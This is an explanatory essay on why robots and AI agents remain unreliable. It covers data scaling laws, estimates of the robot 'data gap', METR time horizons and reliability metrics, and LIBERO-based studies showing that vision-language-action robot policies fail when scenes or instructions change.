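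Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robot's failure rate also follows a power law, with an exponent of 0.3. Doubling the data then multiplies failures by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, a reduction of 19%. To cut failures tenfold, the developers need to multiply the data by 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150. The exponent makes an enormous difference:

| Exponent | Fewer failures after doubling the data | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
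|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 10 billion times as much |
| 0.3 | 19% | 2,150 times as much |
| 0.5 | 29% | 100 times as much |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as much |

With an exponent of 0.3, a company that has 1,000 hours of data and a 10% failure rate would need about 2.15 million hours to reach 1%. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week in November 2025. At that pace, collecting the data would take about four years. A company with the same failure rate at 500,000 hours would need more than a billion hours, which would take over 2,000 years at the same pace.

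Generalist's own success rates improved far faster than this. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, its data grew from 270,000 hours to just over 500,000, while average failures on the three tasks in the table above fell from 36% to 1%. With an exponent of 0.3, failures would have fallen only to about 30%. The exponent would have to be nearly 6 for the extra data alone to explain the result. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, and the company lists several candidates, including better pretraining methods, practice with feedback on the results, human guidance and changes to how the model runs on the robot. The jump from 64% to 99% is encouraging for the prospect of rapid progress in robotics, but it is weak evidence that more data caused the improvement.

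The fitted law also predicts how closely a model matches recorded movements, not how often the box ends up folded, which is what matters to a customer. Generalist did find in blind comparisons that more pretraining raised success rates on real robots, but it didn't fit a similar law to those rates. The best results came from models that had both the full pretraining and more than 550 hours of data on the tasks. Models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

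As written, the formula has no floor, so with enough data the error would approach zero. If some errors come from information missing from every recording, a constant E has to go in front:

L(D) = E + (D_c / D)^α

More of the same data cannot bring the error below E. Brooks's complaint about touch implies that E is large for dexterous work. If so, the remedy is a different kind of recording. Generalist itself found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than the volume. Similarly, Black and colleagues found that more locations helped even when the number of examples stayed the same. The number of hours a company has recorded is therefore only a rough measure of its progress.

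### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that collecting enough data will take far longer than most enthusiasts assume. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data reported at the time contained about one year's worth. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on a comparable amount would arrive in 100,000 years.

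He did not mean this as a forecast. It assumes that robots need as much experience as language models, that an hour of reading is equivalent to an hour of movement, and that nobody speeds up data collection. The last assumption is already out of date if recordings from wearable devices count. Generalist's half a million hours come to about 57 years, and 10,000 hours a week adds about 59 more each year. Reaching 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years at that pace, or about eleven if the pace doubled every year.

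Nobody knows whether 100,000 years is the right target. Levine told Patel that his company's dataset was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than those used to train models on text and images together, a much smaller gap than Goldberg's factor of 100,000. The two measure data differently, and Levine warned that any comparison is difficult because successive moments in a robot recording are so alike. He thinks robots probably need as much experience as language models did, but he isn't sure. Robots built on vision-language models also start with useful knowledge from text and images, though not of how hard to grip a wet glass.

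### Where the data could come from

In simulation, a robot can practise for as long as its developers can pay for computing. Goldberg accepts that this works for flying, walking and even backflips. Simulated practice is much less reliable for handling objects, where the result depends on slight deformations and changes in friction that are very hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

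*Fifty Failures a Day*, an essay from the venture capital firm Airtree, explains how training makes this worse. Exact contact physics is too slow to compute, so simulators approximate it. MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, lets solid objects sink slightly into each other. Over millions of attempts, a policy learns movements that depend on these approximations and fail on real objects. Developers can prepare a robot for uncertain friction by varying the friction during training, but no simulator yet handles cloth, food or cardboard accurately. Simulation does help when the robot will stay in one place. MIT's RialTo system builds a virtual copy of a room from a phone scan and trains the robot in it. The essay reports that the resulting policies are about 67% more robust than those trained on demonstrations alone.

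Video of people at work is plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, roughly a third of his gap. But software can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images, and he does not expect that to change soon. Levine also worries that video contains far too much information. A network that has to predict everything in a street scene might learn to predict the clouds but not the pedestrians. He thinks a robot with a task will learn more from video because the task determines which details matter, just as people learn more from watching tennis if they know they will have to play it. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models began to transfer skills from human video to robots as it scaled up their training.

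Generalist's devices record people's movements directly, so the movements don't have to be recovered from video. People can also work faster with the devices than through a teleoperated robot, which gives the operator no sense of force. Recording still takes a lot of labour. One Chinese robotics executive estimated that matching the first 270,000 hours would take about 1,000 people more than half a year and perhaps a full year, according to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is only one or two hours of usable recording per person per working day.

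Levine and Goldberg both favour having robots collect data while they do paid work. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would record 10,000 years of experience every year and reach Goldberg's total in ten years. They would also record their own mistakes, which could help with the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell analysed. Levine thinks household work suits this kind of learning better than driving does, because a robot that folds a shirt badly can see the result and try again. While developing π0.5, Levine's team also found that they could improve the model by telling the robot aloud which step to do next.

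Some early evidence suggests that this works. Physical Intelligence trained a later model on its experience of making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry, and *Fifty Failures a Day* quotes the company's claim that this more than doubled the rate of work on some of the hardest tasks. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. But Levine acknowledges in his summary of his 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, that most robot learning systems still rely mainly on demonstrations.

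A working fleet can also produce a lot of data without much variety. Ten thousand robots sorting parcels will learn very little about dishwashers. And a robot has to be useful before anyone will pay for it to work, so Goldberg wants companies to combine learning with conventional engineering, such as hand-designed motion planning that they can test piece by piece. Once the robots are dependable enough to sell, they can gather data for related tasks. His company has a commercial interest in this approach, but he still expects learning from data to surpass conventional engineering eventually. He disagrees with the data view mainly about how soon that will happen.

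Levine doesn't think volume alone will be enough either. Patel asked him why Physical Intelligence didn't hire 100 times as many people to operate robots. Levine replied that more of the same data would probably take a robot from ten tasks to a hundred. Making it robust, fast and sensible in unusual cases may require other kinds of data, and in September 2025 his company was still working out which.

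## The view that reliability is a separate and slower problem

A robot can have every skill a job needs and still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. Some engineers and researchers think this is now the main obstacle. They expect machines to keep learning new tasks quickly but think the last few failures in each task will take much longer to remove.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls this the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, the second nine is 99%, and the third is 99.9%. Each nine takes about as much work as the one before, he told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025; AGI is artificial general intelligence). He thinks his team got through two or three nines in five years. He remembers a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014,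 which made him think driverless cars were very close.

The same effort therefore removes fewer and fewer failures. Going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents nine failures in every hundred attempts, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine in every thousand. Karpathy thinks the gap between a demonstration and a product is largest where failure has serious consequences. He puts serious software in this category along with driving, since one mistake in a program can expose the personal data of millions of people.

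Karpathy's rule that each nine takes a constant amount of work is much more hopeful than a power law like the one Generalist fitted to its training errors, in which each further nine multiplies the amount of data needed. Constant work per nine is plausible only if something besides more data removes the failures. Karpathy describes a product running into "pockets of behavior that need patching", which suggests that engineers find and fix one kind of failure after another.

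By the rule of three, proving each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as many trials without a failure.

Karpathy's rule comes from experience, and he offers no measurements for it. Patel objected that much of the work on driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, which developers can now get from pretrained language and vision models. Building a new application might then be more like taking an existing driverless car to another city. Karpathy replied that he wasn't sure how much of this the pretrained models provide, because language models still make many mistakes.

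### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the difference. The team, which includes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argues that an average success rate leaves out most of what a user needs to know. Two software agents might each succeed 60% of the time. If one always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, its owner can learn which jobs to give it. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, its owner can't safely give it any of them. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that agents still fail roughly one attempt in three, but that figure could describe either kind of agent.

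To separate the two, the team runs each task several times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. The agent that always solves the same tasks scores 1. The one with a 60% chance on everything scores 0.04, if there are enough runs to estimate p accurately. This is one of twelve measures, which the team groups under four headings.

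| Heading | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether that confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
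| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Robustness in this sense is partly about novelty, since a reworded request is a small change from a familiar one.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks in GAIA required web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. The tasks in τ-bench simulated airline customer service, and the team used only 26 of the 50 because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times, with deliberate randomness in its output switched off where the model allowed it. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

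Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but several did worse when the team merely reworded a request.

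Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, and they broke fewer rules, though charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the most common breach. On GAIA, however, newer models were not noticeably better at giving their wrong answers lower confidence than their right ones, a distinction users need to decide which answers to check.

These results support the reliability view, but an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1 on it. A better model that solves the same task in three runs out of five scores only 0.04. The flat trend could therefore partly reflect newer models beginning to solve tasks that older ones always failed. The same effect might help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so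 vary more from run to run. They also acknowledge that their sample is narrow, with two sets of tasks and a single agent design for each.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself may take much more or less time.

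Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the agents' success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The researchers had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

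The difference remained large in 2026. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" at a 50% success rate but only 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. In January, METR (2026) had acknowledged that its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked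 models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

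### From 50% to 99%

Employers rarely want a worker who finishes half the jobs. To estimate what horizons look like at higher success rates, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task (again in human working time). If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

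S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

so each further h halves the chance of success, as with radioactive decay. This is the arithmetic of the fifty-step chore again, with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would complete 25% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours, and its 99% horizon only 14 minutes.

The model also implies a rough timetable for the march of nines. Each further nine shortens the horizon about tenfold, and recovering that length takes about 3.3 doublings. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues estimated for the years since 2019, an agent would gain a nine on tasks of a given length about every 23 months. If they doubled every four months, it would take about 13 months.

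The model implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 3 hours, rather than the 5 hours the model would predict from a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The 16 hours is a minimum, so the real discrepancy may be larger.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on. He compares this with human mortality, which is high in infancy and then very low for many years. The chance of success becomes

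S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, while people's was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted that his constant rate was probably wrong. Agents should do better on long tasks than his model predicts, but worse on short ones.

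The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours. The constant-rate curve uses only that number. The other two also pass through Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon. The log-logistic curve is the type METR fits.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 26 min | 14 min | 25% |
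| Weibull | 3 h 6 min | 1 h 3 min | 2 min | 33% |
| Log-logistic | 3 h 6 min | 1 h 11 min | 4 min | 36% |

When Hamilton fitted the Weibull and log-logistic curves to the full data, they diverged even more. The Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's, according to Ord, and the data weren't enough to determine which was right. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

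Even the falling failure rate may not show that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). For example, suppose an agent starts equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, and each hour it fails half of the remaining hard tasks and 5% of the remaining easy ones. In the first hour, it fails 27.5% of all its tasks. In the third hour, it fails only about 15% of those remaining, because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though its failure rate on each kind of task hasn't changed.

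Repeated runs can help to separate these explanations. With a constant failure rate, the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed equals the chance that a single two-hour run does. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, the two short runs are less likely to both succeed, because the agent goes through the riskier early period twice, and if the rate rises, they are more likely to. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For five leading models in an earlier version of the data, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also warns that the rate may only appear to rise because human time is a loose guide to a task's difficulty.

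Another result that Zhao cites from the same data complicates the reliability view. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Many of those tasks were presumably far too easy or too hard for the agent, but the difference suggests that its success depends heavily on the task and less on luck. An agent may therefore do some tasks at its 50% horizon dependably and others never, rather than having an even chance on each. An employer would still have to find out which tasks the agent can do, and on GAIA the agents' own confidence had not become a noticeably better guide.

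### Reliability in physical work

Robots have reached high success rates in some physical jobs. Most of the figures below come from Rivière and Denain's February 2026 survey.

| Work | Reported reliability | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in warehouses | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Roboticists, as estimates in interviews |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | Probably DYNA, though the survey doesn't name who counted |
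| Sorting parcels for an hour (Figure) | About 95% | Figure, which also released an uncut video |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Physical Intelligence |
| Folding harder items such as jeans | 75% | Physical Intelligence |

The table contains no independent measurements. DYNA's run is the most informative about reliability, because the robot folded more than 850 napkins without human intervention. Its 99.4% success rate means about five failures. If each napkin is an independent trial, the true failure rate probably lies between 0.2% and 1.4%. DYNA's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing the quality check, so about 2,000 would have failed.

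The warehouse figure also depends on people. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks and stows items from books to bags of sweets, alerts a person in the rare cases when it cannot handle something. This is the practical use of what Rabanser and colleagues call predictability. A robot that fails on one item in a hundred can be useful if it stops for help, but may not be if it crushes the item without warning.

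Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks. They judged two, warehouse picking and underwater navigation, to be in full commercial use, and two more, delivering food and carrying people around large buildings, to be in limited use. Sorting parcels, folding laundry and tidying bedrooms worked reasonably well in controlled trials. The other seven, including cooking, cleaning a kitchen and assembling furniture, still had severe limits or had been demonstrated only in part.

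Their explanation is that autonomy works where the setting is controlled or forgiving. A warehouse is controlled because its owner can keep people out of the robot's way, arrange the shelves to suit the arm and leave the layout alone. Open water is far less controlled but forgiving, since a vehicle that drifts slightly off course usually has time to correct itself. Similarly, a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off its path without trouble, but the same error when it reaches for a glass means missing or breaking it. Cooking is neither controlled nor forgiving, because kitchens vary widely and mistakes such as burning an onion often can't be undone.

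The pattern helps explain how a machine with limited abilities can be dependable, but it doesn't show that reliability is separate from novelty. Controlling the setting removes much of the novelty, so we can't infer from a warehouse robot's 99% how much its reliability would fall in an unfamiliar kitchen. Results with uniform napkins have the same limitation. The survey also predates some of the results in the previous section, including the 99% average that Generalist reported for GEN-1 in April 2026.

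### Does general ability bring reliability with it?

Supporters of the data view can reply that reliability grows out of general ability, because a more capable system notices and repairs its mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. They read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much more likely than older ones to change course after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. But agents still struggled when a task gave them no clear feedback or required them to look for information themselves.

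Recovering from mistakes can add whole nines to reliability, as the retries in the fifty-step chore did. If a robot gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps end in failure, even though it makes mistakes as often as before.

There is some evidence of this in robotics. Anthropic found that newer language models supervising a robot's VLA were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail, and less likely to approve whatever the VLA proposed. Earlier supervisors had destroyed most of the VLA's value, while the best recent ones preserved most of it.

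Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. They think this is irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect and researchers keep making the tests harder. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. However, their results partly support the view that reliability improves with accuracy. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than models that don't, though reliability improved less than accuracy.

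Whether reliability is the slower problem depends on the measure. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, which is nearly the same rate. Models reached a given horizon later at 80% reliability than at 50%, but the delay didn't grow. A fivefold difference between the horizons amounts to about 2.3 doublings, or roughly 16 months at that pace.

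That comparison covers software tasks with clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 post, the commentator Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI to argue that progress on messier work has been slower. He says the 80% horizon on this work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. His comparison is less direct if staff gave the agents harder jobs as the agents improved. Still, if Naam is right, gains on tidy tests are a poor guide to reliability in real work, where it matters. Nobody has shown that 99% horizons are growing as fast as 50% horizons in either setting.

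### Where the three views disagree

The three views are largely compatible. A robot could lack touch data, have seen too few kitchens and also drop one cup in fifty for no obvious reason. The views differ over which problem matters most, so they lead to different expectations on four points.

| Point in dispute | Learning from examples has a limit | More data and experience will be enough | Reliability is a separate problem |
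|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scenes | Success falls sharply once a change goes beyond the training examples | The fall shrinks as training scenes become more varied | Failures remain common even before anyone changes the scene |
| New tasks | Robots succeed only at close relatives of trained tasks | Robots increasingly combine old skills to do new tasks | Robots manage new tasks sometimes, but not dependably |
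| Unfamiliar reasoning | Models fail when familiar patterns no longer apply | Broader training and practice carry over to new problems | Models can find the answer but miss it on other runs |
| Surprises in deployment | Rare events keep causing failures that no training set covers | Working fleets meet rare events and learn from them | Each further nine requires another long round of finding and fixing failures |

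Testing these expectations requires repeated trials of both the familiar case and the changed one. If a robot puts the carrot on the plate 95 times out of 100, but only 40 times out of 100 after someone moves the plate, it has trouble with novelty. If it succeeds 60 times out of 100 in both cases, the robot is unreliable, but moving the plate didn't make it worse.

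## How robots perform when a familiar task is changed

A robot policy that scores above 90% on a standard test may have memorized the test's particular setup rather than learned the task. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to check for this by altering LIBERO, the test on which most developers of vision-language-action models (VLAs) report their results.

### The LIBERO benchmark

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, released in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Developers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot might pick up the black bowl next to the cookie box and put it on a plate. In the Object suite, it puts a named item, such as the salad dressing, in a basket. The Goal suite includes tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. The Long suite has longer tasks, such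 as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it.

Developers train a model on demonstrations of these tasks and then test it on the same tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the starting positions of the objects change between training and testing, and by too little for a person to notice. The instruction, the objects, the background and the definition of success stay the same. A policy could therefore score well by learning roughly where to reach in each of 40 scenes.

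A high LIBERO score is still evidence of reliability on familiar tasks. But the test barely covers even the mildest form of novelty, a moved object, so it provides almost no evidence of how robots handle greater changes.

### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated ten openly available models, changing one aspect of the test at a time. The table shows the models' average score for each kind of change.

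| What changed | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 77% and 98% |
| Position or angle of the main camera | 28% | 0% and 66% |
| Starting pose of the robot arm | 31% | 4% and 50% |
| Noise or blur in the images | 51% | 12% and 79% |
| Layout (extra objects, or a moved target) | 61% | 32% and 77% |
| Lighting | 61% | 4% and 92% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65% | 27% and 84% |
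| Background and table textures | 68% | 15% and 93% |

Four of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA, so the averages cover fewer than ten distinct designs. The spread between models matters as much as the average. Under new lighting, OpenVLA itself fell from 77% to 4%, while one of its successors, trained on all four suites together, fell only from 98% to 92%.

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest were large. They moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene, or as much as 75 degrees around it. A factory can avoid such changes by bolting the camera down, but a robot that carries its cameras around a house will see the same sink from a different angle each time it approaches.

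Adding a camera to the robot's wrist can fix some of the weakness. When the main camera was moved to new positions, OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, scored 60% with a wrist camera and 17% without one. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of the bowl stays much the same wherever the main camera is placed.

Changes also did more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. For example, if dim light and a noisy image each reduced success from 100% to 80%, and their effects were independent, success with both would be 64%. When Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, success was consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts. Real kitchens rarely change in only one way, so tests of single changes probably make these models look more robust than they are.

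### Moving the target

The layout score of 61% combines results from two kinds of change. Adding irrelevant objects made little difference to five of the models, but success fell much further when Fei and colleagues moved the object the robot had to pick up.

Zhou and colleagues ran a harder test with moved objects on OpenVLA and two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5. All three score above 90% on the standard test. When the objects were in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 failed every attempt on the Goal suite, and π0.5 succeeded in 38% of its attempts. The robots often reached for where the object used to be.

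OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object had moved more than about 0.2 units in the simulator (20 centimetres, if the unit is the metre), while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. A robot that merely replayed a recorded movement would miss once the object moved further than the width of its gripper. So the policies seem to locate objects to some extent, but only near where they saw them in training.

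### Signs of memorisation

Three further tests led Zhou and colleagues to conclude that the high scores mostly reflect rote memorisation. They asked for the salad dressing but put a tin of alphabet soup in its place, and the robot picked up the soup. When they left the place empty, the robot closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the robot still fetched the salad dressing, with nearly the same movements as before.

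None of these tests had a correct response available to the robot. A person who had put the salad dressing away fifty times and then heard gibberish might well put it away again, or would ask what the speaker meant. These policies cannot ask, and their training contains no examples of waiting or refusing. Grasping at empty air is still a bad sign, because it shows that the policy did not check that the object was there before acting.

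Fei and colleagues ran a better test, in which the robots could have succeeded. They left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Their success rate dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the original object.

This is unsurprising given the training method. If every demonstration in a scene ends with the soup in the basket, the network can predict the demonstrator's movements from the images alone, so it does not need to learn to use the words.

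Two results suggest that these robots do more than repeat themselves. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero, so the policies do depend on what they see. In *LIBERO-MOR*, a November 2026 study of seven models, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding a single irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.5% of its usual level. Yet Fei and colleagues had found that the same model did about as well on the Object suite with no instruction at all. Words clearly affect this model, but not in a sensible way. The cause could simply be the format of the longer instruction, since five of the other six models kept 60% or more of their usual success.

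A policy can look robust to rewording because it ignores its instructions. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller policy they trained from scratch. Rewording the instruction lowered ACT's success rate by less than one percentage point, and even random English words made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that ACT was not using the instruction. On two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its usual success when the instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, 72% with no instruction, 88% with an instruction for another task and 91% with random words. It used the instruction but handled harmless rewording badly. A test of robustness to wording therefore needs to be paired with one in which the new wording calls for a different action.

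### Do newer models hold up better?

Chen and colleagues applied 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths, to all 40 LIBERO tasks. They ran 93,800 trials, including trials of the unchanged tasks.

| Model | Unchanged | Average over all changes |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97% | 63% |
| TBD-VLA | 96% | 60% |
| CogACT | 94% | 58% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95% | 57% |
| AVA-VLA | 95% | 50% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93% | 49% |
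| UniVLA | 79% | 40% |

TBD-VLA, AVA-VLA and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 date from 2026, CogACT from 2024 and the others from 2025. As a group, the newer models did no better than the older ones. These scores can't be compared with those Fei and colleagues reported to measure progress, because the two studies used different mixtures of changes.

Covering part of the camera image reduced performance the most, leaving the models with 33% of their usual success on average. False readings of the gripper's position left 39%, and delayed commands left 48%. Adding an irrelevant object to the table had a smaller effect, leaving 78%. With motion blur, the models kept anywhere from 2% of their usual success, for UniVLA, to 69%, for the best model. Many of these changes imitate faulty equipment rather than an unfamiliar situation, and they are severe at full strength. The largest mask hides 40% of the image,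 which would make the task harder for a person too.

*VLA-GAUGE* (October 2026) found a much larger fall. Xiao, Ye and colleagues built 270 new scenes in the LIBERO simulator and ran twelve models 50 times on each scene. The models averaged 33% in scenes that stayed within the range of LIBERO's training data, and 7% in scenes that went beyond it, with new kinds of object, layout or instruction. SimpleVLA-RL, whose developers had reported 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 12% in the first group of scenes and 1% in the second.

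Part of this fall may come from a strict time limit. The robots had only 10% more steps than people needed on average, so a robot that moved correctly but too slowly counted as a failure. But the limit can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of scene unless the robots slowed down in unfamiliar ones.

π0.5 was far ahead, with 64% inside the training range and 46% outside it. The next best model scored 47% and 15%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefits from its training on many kinds of data. Size is not the explanation, since it has 3 billion parameters and beat five models with 7 to 9 billion. Morgan and colleagues also found that visual changes cost π0.5 only 8 to 10 points of success on average, against about 29 for ACT. These results support the view that broader data narrows the gap, though a comparison between whole models can't separate the effect of the data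 from that of the design.

Even π0.5 did badly when many things changed at once. Xiao and colleagues tested three combinations of changes, and it kept 43%, 18% and 5% of its usual success. The last combination involved eight changes. They had chosen these combinations because they did the most damage to two models, including π0.5, so the results are close to the worst case.

Colosseum V2 also supports the view that robots are unreliable even on familiar tasks. After 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 succeeded in only 21% of attempts on the one-arm tasks and 13% on the two-arm tasks in their original form. ACT succeeded in 29% and 45%. These tasks include threading and inserting a plug, which are harder than most of LIBERO's. A policy with such low scores has fewer successes to lose, so a small drop after a change is weaker evidence that it can handle novelty.

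These studies show that newer open models are not necessarily more robust. None of them tested the latest proprietary systems, such as Figure's Helix 2.5 or Generalist's GEN-1, so they cannot show how much proprietary models have improved.

### Repair by varied training

If the policies fail because their training scenes were too alike, more varied scenes should help. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful trajectories under varied conditions and further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall score on their altered tasks rose from about 68% to 80%.

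| What changed | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 56% | 93% |
| Image noise | 79% | 89% |
| Layout | 69% | 78% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 22% | 30% |
| Wording | 81% | 86% |
| Background | 91% | 94% |
| Lighting | 93% | 95% |

Most of the weakness to new camera positions disappeared, but most of the weakness to a new starting pose remained. One plausible reason is that a new camera position changes the images but not the movements the robot has to make, so the policy only has to recognise a familiar scene from a new angle. When the arm starts somewhere else, the policy has to produce new movements to reach the bowl.

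A much smaller repair can also work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, adapted π0.5 to new camera positions with one human demonstration per task. They left the parts of the network that interpret the instruction and produce movements as they were, and adjusted only the numbers, or features, that its vision component extracts from each image. If F stands for these features, the adjustment is

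F′ = (1 + γ)F + β

where γ rescales each feature and β shifts it. The same γ and β apply to every part of the image, so the policy has to learn only about 4,000 numbers. Success from the new positions rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger adjustment inside the vision component, with 4.7 million numbers, raised it to 90.8%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the policy still had the skill it needed but was misreading the scene. Their result suggests that a fall from above 90% to below 50% does not always mean that the robot lacks the skill. It is also consistent with the learning theory described earlier, in which a few examples from a new setting can be very valuable.

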